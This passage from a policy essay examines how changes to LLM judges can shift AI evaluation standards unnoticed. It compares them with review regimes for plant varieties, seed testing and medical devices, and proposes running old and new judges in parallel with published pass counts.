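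The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to a requirement. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result should reflect what the evaluators set out to test, hold up in real conditions and come out the same when someone repeats the work. These requirements apply to each evaluation separately, so a company could meet all three with last year's judge and again with this year's, and still have moved the line between acceptable and harmful answers. Such criterion drift shows only when someone compares the two evaluations.

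AI laboratories largely decide how much to disclose about their automated graders. OpenAI's table of MultiChallenge results under two graders is a good example of disclosure. A reader who gets a single score, without the grader's name and version, can't tell how much the score depends on the grader.

NIST has also started its own testing programme. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the agency tests models on blind data, with a limited number of models and tasks at first. As in a variety test, the official tester controls the trial, not the applicant. But AI developers take part in NIST's programme voluntarily, while a breeder must pass the DUS test to get rights over a variety.

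| | Who decides | What is frozen | What triggers a new review | Do old and new run in parallel? | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant variety tests | UPOV's committee on guidance, each office on its own tests | The published method, until UPOV revises it | Nothing specific | If the office chooses | A breeder whose application fails |
| Seed laboratories | ISTA's committees and the laboratory | The written test method | Technology not equivalent to an analyst | Not required | No route in ISTA's policy |
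| AIM-NASH in Europe | European Medicines Agency | Version, purpose and scanner | A major change | Not required, but a major change needs new validation data | Anyone could comment on the draft, but patients have no right to a trial place |
| Medical devices with a change plan | FDA, once, in advance | The permitted changes and their tests | A change outside the plan | If the plan includes it | The manufacturer |
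| LLM judges | Whoever runs the evaluation | Grader and rubric, if the evaluator follows the guidance | Nothing | Occasionally | No formal route |

### Would a procedure for judges be worth the cost?

A qualification process like AIM-NASH's would make little sense for most LLM judges. Providers keep withdrawing old models, so a review lasting years could approve a judge that no longer existed. An evaluator could freeze a downloadable judge, but its accuracy might suffer.

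A change plan fits better because it sets the procedure for replacing a judge but leaves the choice of model open. An evaluator could commit in advance to run the old and new judges on the same answers, publish how many pass under each, and rescore earlier results if the difference exceeds a stated limit. This check takes only a few hundred calls to the judges and two or three days of labelling. An outside reviewer and a delayed release would take considerably more time and money.

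Whether that extra burden is justified depends on what the score is used for. A developer comparing two drafts of a prompt needs no procedure. For a public leaderboard, naming the judge's version and announcing changes is probably enough, since a wrong ranking does limited harm and others can repeat the test. A company that uses a judge to decide whether a system is safe to release should have to do more, and an outside evaluator should hold the anchors. When a judge's scores are used to mark exams or rank grant applications, they affect individuals, and the case for notice, reasons and an appeal is as strong as it was for Colorado's benefits.

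The first of two serious objections is that openness helps people cheat. A developer who knows the anchors and the exact rubric can train a model to satisfy them, which is why the International Network suggests keeping some benchmark questions private. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by publishing the counts and the rules for changing judges while keeping the cases secret. Medicine hardly has this problem, because patients can't change their liver tissue to suit a scoring program.

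The other objection is that a procedure can keep a bad standard in place. A strict limit on changed verdicts would have blocked the newer Gemma judge, even though it was probably better. Evaluators should be allowed to exceed the limit if they show that the new judge is better and announce a break in the series, as Arena did when it redefined one of its scores.

An appeals process would do less for AI evaluation than these measures. People appeal when a standard becomes too strict for them. A breeder who gets a right because a threshold has fallen won't complain, and neither will a company whose model passes its own safety test because the new judge is lenient. People the model might harm would have reason to object, but they probably won't know that the judge has changed.
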